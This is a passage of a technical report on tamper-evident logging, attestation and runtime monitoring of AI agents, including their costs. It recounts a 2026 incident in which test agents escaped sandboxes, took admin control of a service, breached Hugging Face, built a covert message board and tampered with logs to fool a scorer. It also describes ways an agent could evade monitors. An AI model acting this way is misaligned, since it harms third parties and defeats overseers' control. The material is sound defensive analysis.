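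Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree, and each level adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a tree of *N* records therefore needs about log₂*N* hashes. For a million records, 20 hashes are enough (log₂1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

The bank could use such a proof to show a regulator one disputed connection without handing over the other 999,999 records. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each record's contents with a separate key, so the operator can disclose one record without making the others readable. They build one tree for each batch of records and chain the roots. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the anchored value is

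*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

If someone deletes a whole batch, the next anchored value no longer matches the one before it.

Merkle trees already protect the certificates that secure web connections. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the idea to agents, explains that certificate logs also support *consistency proofs*, which show that a newer version of a log extends an older one without changing it. This exposes a fork. The paper also cites a design that needs only a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events.

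### Remote attestation

A valid chain doesn't identify the software that wrote it, since a modified monitor can build one just as well as the original. If the monitor runs in a confidential virtual machine, the bank can use *remote attestation* to check which software started there:

1. As the machine starts, trusted firmware or hardware hashes its initial contents. In Arm's design, Abdollahi and colleagues explain, these include the kernel and its start-up settings. The resulting hash is the *measurement*.
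2. The bank sends the machine a new random number, the *challenge*.
3. The platform puts the measurement and the challenge in a report and signs it with a key that the software in the machine can't reach.
4. The bank checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurement with the one it expects from the approved software.

The challenge shows that the report was signed recently, because an older report would contain a different number. However, the measurement of the initial contents still describes the machine as it was when it started, which may have been months earlier.

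An attacker who exploits a bug in the running monitor doesn't change that measurement. Arm also lets software add measurements while the machine runs, but an attacker has no reason to add one that would reveal the attack. Abdollahi and colleagues also say that attestation doesn't prove that an agent is honest, and a web page can manipulate an agent without changing the measured software.

Who signs the report also matters. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the signature traces back to Intel for Intel's confidential machines and to Amazon Web Services (AWS) for its Nitro Enclaves, which isolate software on the company's servers. A bank that rented servers from AWS and wanted protection from AWS itself would gain little from a signature that traces back to AWS.

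*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that monitors agents on shared scientific computers and tries to cover what happens after start-up. Every second, an eBPF collector signs a report listing the files an agent opened, the amount of data it moved and a hash of its process's state. A central program compares the report with the limits for the agent's task. It also issues random challenges, so that nobody can delay the reports unnoticed.

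AEGIS detected all four types of attack in each of three trials, typically about half a second after the attack. It raised no alerts during six legitimate workflows with 42 actions in total. But Li and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't start with administrator rights. An agent that gained control of the kernel could deceive the collector, as it could any other kernel sensor.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

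Jin and colleagues use attestation to solve a problem for people who use someone else's agent. The developer may advertise a *guardrail*, a program that checks the agent's messages or actions, but the users can't see whether it runs. Proof-of-Guardrail lets them check without revealing the developer's private agent:

1. The developer loads a public program containing the guardrail into a Nitro Enclave, which measures it.
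2. The developer then loads the private agent, which has to send and receive everything through the public program.
3. For a user's message *x* and the agent's response *r*, the program computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*). The enclave signs a report containing *d* and the measurement.
4. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the message and response, and checks both against the signed report.

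A valid proof links the response to the message and to the program that handled them. The design also allows a simpler version that hashes only the response. In that version, a dishonest developer could reuse an old "yes" and its proof to answer a different question.

The researchers tried to cheat their system by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed report, or the response. Verification caught all 10 changes to the code, all 100 to the report, and all 100 to the response. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower, and signing a report took about a tenth of a second.

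They also measured how accurate two guardrails were:

| Guardrail | What it looks for | Share of problems it caught | Share of its warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 54% | 59% |
| Loki | False claims | 81% | 71% |

A user could therefore receive an unsafe response with a valid proof if Llama Guard 3 ran but missed the problem. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can make this more likely by looking for responses that get past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety.

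The measurement may also cover less than a user expects. In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service that the enclave contacted. The proof covered the program that made the request but not the model that answered it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

The agent is also unmeasured, and if it can run commands in the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer contribute only prompts, which would rule out a coding agent that has to run commands there. The bank could instead run a monitor in a separate enclave and use the same method to prove that a particular version of the monitor judged a particular action.

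### Airlock's ledger

Airlock combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and attestation in one log. A program called the *agent ledger* runs in the supervisor's confidential machine, out of the agent's reach. It keeps four kinds of record:

- *Policies*: each network or file policy that the supervisor's machine loads, with its hash, so an investigator can tell which rules applied to a decision.
- *File decisions*: the agent's file requests and whether the policy allowed them, with reads and writes summarised.
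- *Connections*: each new connection that the sandbox opens, with its destination.
- *Outgoing traffic*: each connection and DNS query that leaves the supervisor's machine.

Recording both the sandbox's connections and the outgoing traffic lets an investigator compare them. Traffic that left without a matching request from the sandbox would suggest a fault in the supervisor's own machine or an attack on it.

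The ledger anchors its records in Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones:

1. The ledger numbers each record and adds it to a hash chain.
2. Every two seconds by default, it groups the new records into a window and computes a Merkle root.
3. It sends Azure the root, the latest code in the chain and the range of record numbers, along with the identities of the sandbox and of the machine's current session. The entry also contains as many of the records as fit in 8 kilobytes, and counts of those left out.
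4. Azure returns a signed receipt, which the ledger stores.

Azure accepts entries only from the holder of a particular key, but the key alone doesn't show which software used it. The chain therefore begins with an attestation report that contains hashes of the key's certificate and the session's identifier. An investigator can trace an entry to the key, and the key to the software that the platform measured. If a forger copied the genuine report to the start of a false chain, the key or session of the false entries wouldn't match the hashes in the report.

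If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine, the last few seconds of records remain exposed because Azure has not yet stored them. These may include file accesses, unencrypted web requests and DNS queries, but not new HTTPS connections, which wait for their anchor.

The records that must be anchored first don't include DNS lookups, which is a gap because a lookup can itself leak data. The supervisor still checks DNS requests against the policy, but if an attacker leaked data through an allowed query and then quickly took over the machine, the evidence might disappear. An operator who worries about this could hold unusual queries until Azure has stored a record of them.

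The 8-kilobyte limit leaves a smaller gap. An entry has room for about 40 records of 200 bytes each. If an attacker later deleted the local log, investigators would know how many other records the window contained, but not their contents. An agent could try to exploit this by creating many files just before the action it wanted to hide. Keeping a full copy of the log on another machine would close the gap.

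The investigators also have to trust Azure to keep the entries and show them the current version. A bank that already rents its servers from Microsoft might prefer to also keep a copy of the roots with another company. Each root is 32 bytes, so the copy would take up little space.

### When an action leaves no record

Even an intact log from the right software may be missing an action. Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm's agent sends documents by email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

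Zhao proves that no better signature or anchor could reveal an action that the agent left out of its log. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails that a person approved. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical, and so are their signatures and anchors. Any check based only on those logs must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't safely conclude that a person approved every email. This is Ferrando's condition for an exact monitor, applied to an audit.

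The investigators therefore need a record that the agent doesn't write, made at a point that every relevant action must pass through. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify both integrity and completeness from its log and checkpoints, but this can be true only of calls that pass through its own checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. Airlock's ledger can be complete for network and file requests, but not for activity that stays inside the agent's machine.

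*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly, treating the harness as the adversary. A separate process records every request the harness sends to the model and every reply, and software compares this record with the harness's log. Anything missing from the harness's log is an omission, and anything found only there is a fabrication or a rewrite. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications inserted by the researchers, while comparison with the outside record revealed all 28.

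Software has to make the comparison, because giving readers the outside record did not improve their answers. Dai and colleagues point out that the record can show that an agent said something but not that the statement was true.

Proving that an agent broke a rule usually takes less evidence than proving it always followed the rule. Suppose a person must approve every email the agent sends. One sent email with no entry in a complete list of approvals proves that the agent broke this rule, but an auditor has to account for every email to show that the agent followed it.

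Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone reads the records: the exact policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The bank might ask whether every outside connection the agent opened in March went to an approved server, and might name the proxy's log as the evidence. If the log for one day is missing and the other days show no violation, the correct verdict is that the bank can't tell whether the agent complied.

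### Detecting omitted records statistically

Some systems have no independent record to compare against, so Pathak and Jain look for gaps in the usual pattern of events. In their shopping system, an ordering agent normally starts an order, validates it, routes it and confirms it. If the routing record is missing, the remaining sequence is unusual.

They use a *hidden Markov model*, which treats the agent as moving through phases that the monitor can't observe directly. The model learns how likely each phase is to follow another and which records each phase tends to produce. For a sequence of records *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, it adds up the probabilities of every possible series of phases *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

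*P*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) = Σ ∏ *P*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁) × *P*(*e*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

The detector, which caught 92.3% of omissions, raises an alert when the logarithm of this probability falls below a threshold, θ.

Pathak and Jain set the threshold θ so that 5% of the normal training sequences fell below it. If later work resembled the training data, about 1 normal sequence in 20 would therefore cause a false alert. The agents produced 8,000 sequences in 12 hours during the training period, and at that rate there would be roughly 33 false alerts an hour. If an agent omitted a record in 1 of every 1,000 sequences, the system would raise about 51 alerts per 1,000 sequences, of which only about 1 would be genuine.

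The method may also miss records removed from the end of a sequence, as a hash chain without an anchor does. In a standard hidden Markov model, removing the last record can never make a sequence less probable, because many normal sequences begin with the same shorter sequence. To detect this, the model would need to learn how sequences normally end, or the system would need a time limit for the final record.

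Pathak and Jain used known patterns of violation in their tests, and they acknowledge that an agent trying to evade the system might do better. An agent that knew the usual pattern could send a false routing record instead of leaving a gap. An alert of this kind would give the bank a reason to check the proxy's log for the same few minutes, but it wouldn't prove that the agent had hidden something.

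## What does a separate monitor cost?

A separate monitor makes the agent wait while messages pass to another machine, and it takes up processors and memory the agent could otherwise use. The operator also has to store the telemetry, pay for its analysis and sometimes buy special hardware. Collecting less telemetry reduces most of this overhead but discards evidence. Airlock's overhead is the best documented, because Abdollahi and colleagues measured both individual operations and complete agent tasks.

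### Individual operations in Airlock

The socket tests compared two programs in one virtual machine with two programs in Airlock's paired machines. A 64-byte message and its reply took 30.9 microseconds in Airlock and 35.3 in the single machine. At 256 kilobytes, the exchange took 374.5 microseconds in Airlock and 171.8 in the single machine.

Airlock's barrier reduced throughput by 51% to 70% compared with a single machine. When the researchers separated the programs with containers instead, throughput stayed within 13% of the single machine's. Airlock's stronger barrier therefore slows an agent mainly when the agent moves a lot of data, for example in a large download.

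The cost of using files depends on how often a request has to reach the supervisor's machine:

| File operation | Change in throughput with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Rereading data already in the guest's memory | Within 1% |
| Reading directly from the disk | 3% to 6% lower |
| Writing 1-megabyte blocks directly to the disk | 10% lower |
| Writing 4-kilobyte blocks directly to the disk | 13% lower |
| Writing 4 kilobytes and waiting for confirmation that the disk has stored them | 35% lower |

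The last operation also had 2.5 times the usual delay. This would slow down a database that confirms every write, but it would barely affect an agent editing source code. Rereading a file adds almost no delay because the request never leaves the agent's machine. Sending every reread to the supervisor would make the record more complete but slow down the file system.

### Why complete tasks slow down less

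Abdollahi and colleagues chose 12 complete tasks from WildClawBench, a set of tests for personal agents. Four tasks relied mostly on the disk, four on memory and computation, and four on the network. An agent called OpenClaw did each task six times on standard OpenShell in one confidential virtual machine and six times on Airlock. OpenClaw's model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran on OpenAI's servers.

In the table, local time is everything except calls to the model and to remote tools such as web search.

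| Tasks | Local time, OpenShell | Local time, Airlock | Change in local time | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 15.3 s | 16.5 s | +8% | −4% |
| Memory and computation | 14.7 s | 19.6 s | +33% | +11% |
| Network | 16.5 s | 25.9 s | +57% | +9% |
| All | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% | +7% |

Total time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spent most of it waiting for its model. If local work takes up a share *s* of a task and slows down by a fraction *g*, the whole task slows down by

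*s* × *g*.

Local work took 18% of the time on OpenShell, so a 33% slowdown in that work accounts for about 6 of the 7 percentage points. Most of the rest came from remote tools, which took about a second longer.

The results for each group of tasks are less reliable than the average, because the same agent can approach a task differently each time. The disk tasks finished 4% sooner on Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps. In the network tasks it took more steps, 13.3 on average instead of 11.2, which accounts for part of the 57% increase in local time shown in the table. Local time per step rose by only 32% in those tasks. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct, so a run in which the agent gave up early would count as a fast one.

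The overhead would be more noticeable with a faster model. If model calls took a tenth of the time and everything else stayed the same, Airlock would lengthen the average task by about 24%. The local overhead would also be more noticeable during a long software build, because the agent makes few model calls while the build runs.

The overhead also matters more when many agents share a server. While one agent waits for its model to respond, the others can use the processor, so extra local work reduces the number of agents the server can run, even if each user notices only a small delay.

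Airlock's outside ledger adds another 4%, bringing the average task to 95.0 seconds, about 11% longer than on OpenShell. Each new HTTPS connection waits an average of 259 milliseconds for the ledger to store its record. A task opens an average of 14.6 such connections, mostly to reach the model, and these waits add 3.8 seconds. An agent that kept one connection to its model open could avoid much of this delay, since only new connections wait. Recording file requests added just 0.07 seconds per task.

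### Processors, memory and hardware

Airlock's delay figures include some of the effect of reserving processor and memory for its supervisor. The researchers gave each setup three virtual processors and 3 gigabytes of memory. On OpenShell, everything ran in one machine with all of these resources. On Airlock, the supervisor's machine used one processor and 1 gigabyte, leaving the agent's machine with two-thirds of the total. Some of the slowdown may therefore come from the agent's smaller machine rather than from communication between the two machines.

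An operator could avoid that part of the delay by adding resources for the supervisor. With the prototype's allocation, 1,000 agents would need another 1,000 virtual processors and another terabyte of memory. A supervisor is probably idle much of the time, so a production system might need less. Each agent also needs two machines, which halves the number of agents that fit on a server with a machine limit. Bodea and colleagues report a limit of about 500 confidential machines per AMD server, so a similar design on those servers could run only about 250 agents on each.

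Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real Arm hardware. On their board, every signal from the network card or disk has to pass through the host before it reaches the supervisor's machine, a detour that newer interrupt hardware can avoid. But the board lacks some memory checks that a real processor would perform, and those could add overhead.

Nono and Kourai tested SEVmonitor, which reads a confidential machine's memory, and found that a single read was 2.6 to 3.6 times as fast through shared memory as over a virtual network. Turning on memory encryption made most of the network tests 17% to 25% slower but had little effect with shared memory. The shared-memory version uses extra processor time because the collector has to keep checking for requests. It sleeps for 200 microseconds between checks so that it doesn't occupy a whole processor.

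### Sensors inside the guest

A sensor in the guest's kernel avoids the second machine, at the price of weaker protection. In their own tests, Zheng and colleagues found that AgentSight made reading a code repository 3.4% slower, writing code 4.9% slower and compiling a program 0.4% slower. Bao and colleagues later tested it on similar tasks beside their own sensor, AgentLoupe, with and without the labels that travel between files and processes:

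| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without labels | AgentLoupe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a repository | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling a program | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

The labels account for most of AgentLoupe's overhead. They added 4.7 seconds to reading the repository and 1.8 seconds to the compilation. The added time was a larger share of the compilation because it took only 23 seconds and involved few model calls.

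AgentSight's overhead for writing code was 4.9% in one study and 2.5% in the other. A difference of a few percentage points between sensors therefore means little unless the same people tested them on the same machine. Even then, with only three or five runs, the difference could be due to chance.

*eBPF-PATROL* (2025) describes a kernel sensor for containers that can also block system calls and end processes. The paper reports an overhead of less than 2.5% on typical container workloads. These workloads were not AI agents, so they may not have included the long waits for a model's response that make a sensor's overhead less noticeable.

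### What a DPU saves

NVIDIA promotes its DPUs by arguing that monitoring on the network card leaves the server's processors free. It describes DOCA Argus, its memory monitor, as having a "zero-overhead design". In a later post, NVIDIA says that Argus uses no host processor time and that its DPU security software detects threats up to 1,000 times as fast as software-only systems that don't install agents on the host. The post includes no measurements to support these claims and doesn't name the slower systems.

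Orenbach and colleagues at NVIDIA report a more modest figure, with BlueGuard detecting threats 4.3 times as fast as earlier research systems. It ran on a BlueField-2, an older card, and monitored tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the host. The paper was peer-reviewed, but its results still need independent confirmation.

Even if the host does no extra work, the card has limited processing power. *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC* (2021) found that 75% to 82% of the card's processor capacity remained free when it only forwarded packets while a server sent traffic at full speed. Decrypting and classifying each message would take much more processing power than forwarding. NVIDIA's Sentry runs on the newer BlueField-4, so these percentages can't predict its performance.

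A university test suggests that a separate monitor can also miss information. In *Runtime Memory Introspection for Behavioral System Monitoring Using DPUs*, Albanna, Choueiri and colleagues used NVIDIA's DOCA App Shield software to read a server's memory from a BlueField card. They could list processes quickly enough to repeat the query often, but listing each process's loaded libraries or handles (references to open files and other resources) was too slow for continuous monitoring. They ran the slow queries in parallel so that the process list stayed current. A monitor built this way may report a new process promptly but be too late in reporting which file it opened.

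### Comparing the figures

The percentages for different systems answer different questions:

| System | What the researchers tested | Reported cost | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Three coding tasks, three runs each | 0.4% to 4.9% more time | Sensor shares the agent's kernel |
| AgentLoupe | Three coding tasks, five runs each | 4.5% to 8.0% more time | Different machine and tasks from AgentSight's own test |
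| *eBPF-PATROL* | Container workloads | Less than 2.5% | No AI agents |
| SEVmonitor with an inner machine | Network throughput | 8.9% to 11% lower on BitVisor and Xen | No memory encryption on the monitored machine |
| Airlock | 12 agent tasks, six runs each | 7% more time, or 11% with the ledger | Baseline already includes a supervisor |
| DOCA Argus | No test described | "Zero overhead", according to NVIDIA | Vendor claim |

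Airlock's 7% overhead is measured against a system that already has a supervisor, and it comes from moving that supervisor into a second machine. AgentSight's figures compare running with a sensor to running without one. An operator who currently runs an agent with no monitoring should expect Airlock to add more than 7%, because OpenShell and the confidential machine also add overhead.

### Storing telemetry from 1,000 agents

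Measurements of single agents don't show what happens to the records afterwards. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, and each produces 200 events a second of 500 bytes each. These are illustrative numbers, but the calculation works the same way for any fleet:

1,000 × 200 × 500 bytes = 100 megabytes per second.

A stream of 100 megabytes per second adds up to 8.64 terabytes a day. Keeping every record for 90 days would take about 778 terabytes before compression or backup copies. The stream, at 800 megabits per second, is also too fast for one of Story and den Besten's $70 data diodes, which carried about 620 megabits per second at their fastest reliable setting.

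Collecting memory instead of events could need even more bandwidth. SEVmonitor moved 476 kilobytes to list 119 processes, because it copies a whole page of memory for each one. Doing this every second for 1,000 machines would move 476 megabytes per second, nearly five times as much as the event stream. The operator could discard most of that data after reading it, so it would burden the network and processors more than storage.

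### What smaller logs leave out

Operators can reduce the 8.64 terabytes by summarising, sampling or filtering. The savings in this table depend on assumptions about the agents' work:

| Method | Assumption | Data per day | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every event | None | 8.64 TB | None of what the sensor captured |
| Summarise file activity | 160 of each agent's 200 events a second are reads and writes, which become 10 summaries | 2.16 TB | The order and timing of individual reads and writes |
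| Filter by process | Half the events come from processes the agent didn't start | 4.32 TB | Delayed actions and actions through other programs |
| Sample events | Keep 1 in 100 at random | 86.4 GB | 99% of events, including important ones |
| Sample agents | Record 10 of the 1,000 in full | 86.4 GB | Everything the other 990 did |

With *summarising*, as in Airlock, investigators still learn that the agent used a file, but the summary does not show when each write happened. If the agent added a harmful command to the upload script, ran the script, and restored the original text before closing the file, the attack might look like an ordinary edit.

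Summaries also help a larger share of records survive an attack on the supervisor. Each agent in this fleet produces 400 raw events in one of Airlock's two-second windows, and the 8-kilobyte entry in the outside ledger has room for about 16 of them. With summaries, each agent produces only 100 records per window, and the entry still has room for about 16.

*Filtering at the source* saves work at every later stage, because the sensor never exports the discarded events. AgentSight's process filter removes a lot of noise, but it would miss Bao and colleagues' scheduled-script attack. A hostile agent can also try to evade a fixed filter by acting through a process that the filter ignores.

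*Random sampling* is harder to evade if the choice happens outside the agent's reach, but it works badly for rare events. If the operator keeps each event with probability *p*, the chance of keeping at least one of *k* relevant events is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.01, a single connection that sends out the bank's source code has a 1% chance of appearing in the log. A session with 521 events, the number AgentSight recorded in its test attack, has a 99.5% chance of leaving at least one event in the log. But on average only about five events would remain, and they might all be routine.

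Recording a few agents in full preserves the sequence of events and is better for learning how agents usually behave, but it would still miss 99% of one-off attacks. For security, the operator should keep every event of the most serious types, such as new outside connections and changes to scripts that run automatically, and sample only routine events.

Another option is to keep the complete log for a short time and summaries for longer. Keeping one day in full and summaries for the previous 89 days would take about 201 terabytes instead of 778. The full log has to be outside the guest, and somebody has to notice a problem within a day, before the details are deleted.

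### Paying a language model to read the record

Analysis can cost far more than storage if a language model reads everything. Zheng and colleagues name the delay and cost of this analysis as a key challenge for AgentSight but don't give a price. AgentSight's analyst model works separately so that the agent doesn't have to wait for it. The measured slowdown therefore doesn't show how much the analysis costs.

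Model providers charge by the *token*, a short piece of text. This rough estimate assumes that a token covers four bytes and that reading a million tokens costs $1. The fleet's 8.64 terabytes a day would then come to 2.16 trillion tokens and cost $2.16 million to read, or $2,160 per agent. Anything the analyst model writes would cost extra. Prices vary widely between models, so the total should be scaled to the model in use.

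AgentSight combined related events in its test attack, which reduced the number of events to about a fourteenth. If the whole fleet's events shrank by the same factor, and merged events were no longer than the originals, the cost would fall to about $153 per agent per day. Merged events probably contain more text, so the real saving would be smaller.

Reading only the agent's messages and tool calls would be cheaper still. In Airlock's baseline tests, the agent took a step about every 8.5 seconds. If each step produced 2,000 tokens of new text, an agent running for 24 hours would produce about 20 million tokens, which would cost $20 to read. But the monitor would miss anything a package did during installation without printing output.

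The monitor may also need to reread earlier steps to understand the latest one. If a task has *n* steps of *m* tokens and the monitor rereads the whole history each time, it reads

*m* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in total. For 10 steps, that is 5.5 times as much as reading each step once. For 100 steps, it is about 50 times as much. The monitor could instead keep a running summary, though the summary might leave out an early detail that becomes important later.

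A language model that has to approve each step in advance also slows the agent down. In Airlock's baseline tests, the agent's own model took about 6.5 seconds per step. If the monitor took equally long and the agent waited for it each time, the average task would grow from 86 seconds to about 152. A smaller model would answer faster, and fixed rules could approve routine steps without consulting a model. The operator could use a slower, more capable model only for the steps that the rules can't settle.

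## Should the monitor act before the action or after it?

In Airlock's tests, having a language model approve every step in advance would have made the average task take about 75% longer. Most operators will therefore want to hold only some of an agent's actions for approval, ideally those that nobody can undo. A monitor can judge the rest afterwards, as long as somebody can stop the agent before the harm grows.

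### What a late verdict can still prevent

An after-the-fact monitor prevents harm only if the response arrives before the harm is complete, and the time available varies enormously. If the coding agent installs a malicious package that hasn't yet sent anything out, the operator can discard the virtual machine an hour later and lose only the work in it. A harmful edit to the upload script does nothing until the next upload. But sending out ten megabytes of source code at 100 megabits per second takes only 0.8 seconds. AEGIS, which typically detected attacks in about half a second, would leave about 0.3 seconds to cut the connection, and a system that waits for a person would respond far too late.

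Operators can repair some harm after it happens, though this takes work. For example, they can't undo an agent's reading of a password, but they can change the password, and little harm is done if nobody has used the old one.

Inline monitoring can prevent all of these harms, but the agent has to wait for each verdict. If a monitor as slow as the agent's own model checked only one step in ten, it would add less than seven seconds to the average task in Airlock's tests.

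An inline monitor also has less evidence, because it only has a record of what the agent has done so far, while an after-the-fact monitor also has the result and what came next. The command that installs a malicious package looks the same as one that installs a safe package, but ten minutes later the record may include a strange process and a connection that nobody asked for. It also takes a series of failed attempts to show that an agent is looking for a way out of its sandbox, because a single failure looks like an ordinary error. OpenAI reports that one of its long-running models often kept trying when it met the limits of its sandbox, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. An inline monitor can keep a record of earlier attempts, but it can't investigate them at length while the agent waits.

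The two kinds of monitor also fail differently. Suppose the monitor is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If an inline monitor fails closed, the agents stop for those 43 minutes. If it fails open, they work unguarded, and an attacker who can crash the monitor can choose when that happens. When an after-the-fact monitor goes down, the agents keep working and the verdicts arrive late, as long as something stores the records in the meantime. Because the agents keep working, the outage is easy to ignore, so the operator should limit how long they may run without a working monitor.

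### Holding only what nobody can undo

A mixed design sorts actions by how easily the operator could reverse them. For the coding agent, it might look like this:

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a package in a disposable virtual machine | Yes, unless the package has already sent data out | Allow, and judge afterwards |
| Editing a project file | Yes, until somebody uses the file | Allow, but hold the change before it leaves the virtual machine |
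| Reading from an approved server | Usually | Allow by a fixed rule, and check the log |
| Sending data to an unfamiliar server | No | Hold for a verdict |
| Deleting the only copy of some data | No | Hold for a person |

A sandbox makes more actions reversible because it delays their effects. In Tracekit Box, the agent can edit files freely, since nothing reaches the project until the developer applies the changes. (Airlock's wait before a new connection opens is a different kind of hold, because it secures the record and doesn't wait for a judgement.)

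OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mixed design called auto-review. When a tool call needs elevated permissions, another model reviews it before it runs, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on records of the agents involved and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they don't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. Agents that persistent might have tried something else.

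The weak point of any mixed design is deciding which actions to hold. An agent can copy a secret into a harmless-looking file and then send the file to an approved service, and neither step looks irreversible. Auto-review has a similar limit, because an action that needs no elevated permission goes ahead without review. Putting the hold at the exits from the sandbox is safer than relying on what each action appears to be for. NVIDIA's Sentry, for example, is meant to quarantine agents at such an exit.

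### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows what its staff knew at each stage:

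| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
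| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service under heavy agent activity | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Nothing, because OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
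| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI received its decisive alert almost eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and that alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Investigators linked the two attacks on 20 July, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

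Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focuses more on the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Both accounts fit the timeline, but they describe different faults, and a company would need to fix both.

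### Missing telemetry and unheeded alerts

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says they did not run on these evaluations. The reasoning was preserved, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, later studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. In this part of the failure, the evidence existed but no monitor was analyzing it.

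Other telemetry may never have existed. Since the incident, OpenAI has been adding sensors to host machines and setting a common minimum for monitoring across its research systems, which suggests that coverage was uneven before.

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, the sensor raised an alert and responders correctly identified where the activity came from, but they let the run continue. More telemetry would not have fixed this. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. One plausible reason is that the evaluation asked agents to exploit security flaws, so an alert about suspicious network activity looked like a sign that the test was working as intended. Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, which came from later runs, but someone would have had to decide whether it was safe to start again.

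The response on 5 July was firmer but still too narrow. Staff repaired the damaged service and removed the access the agents had gained, but the agents' willingness to look for a way out remained. According to OpenAI, staff did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied about the agents. The team that had seen related behaviour in May could have helped them recognise the pattern.

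The incident is also a reason to keep the record where the agent can't edit it. METR and Redwood found that agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions, mainly to convince an automated scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. If the agents had been able to edit the only record, investigators would have had much more trouble working out what happened in those two weeks.

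### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI argues in its technical report that no single control should count as fully reliable. Its new research sandboxes have two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so that a fault in one shouldn't open a path to the internet. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys meant to reveal an intruder, and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls work.

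The largest change in monitoring concerns written reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that works in stages:

1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each stage.
3. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity.
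4. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's monitoring system reviews actions after they happen, but must do so by a deadline. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. In August 2026, OpenAI required it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. By November, OpenAI said that it monitored every internal deployment that uses tools.

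OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the monitor because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour when it reviewed past training and evaluation runs. They may do worse on new kinds of misconduct. An earlier page would also have helped only if the staff who received it had stopped the run, which did not happen on 27 June.

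The new rules for incident response therefore matter as much as the new monitors. OpenAI is defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

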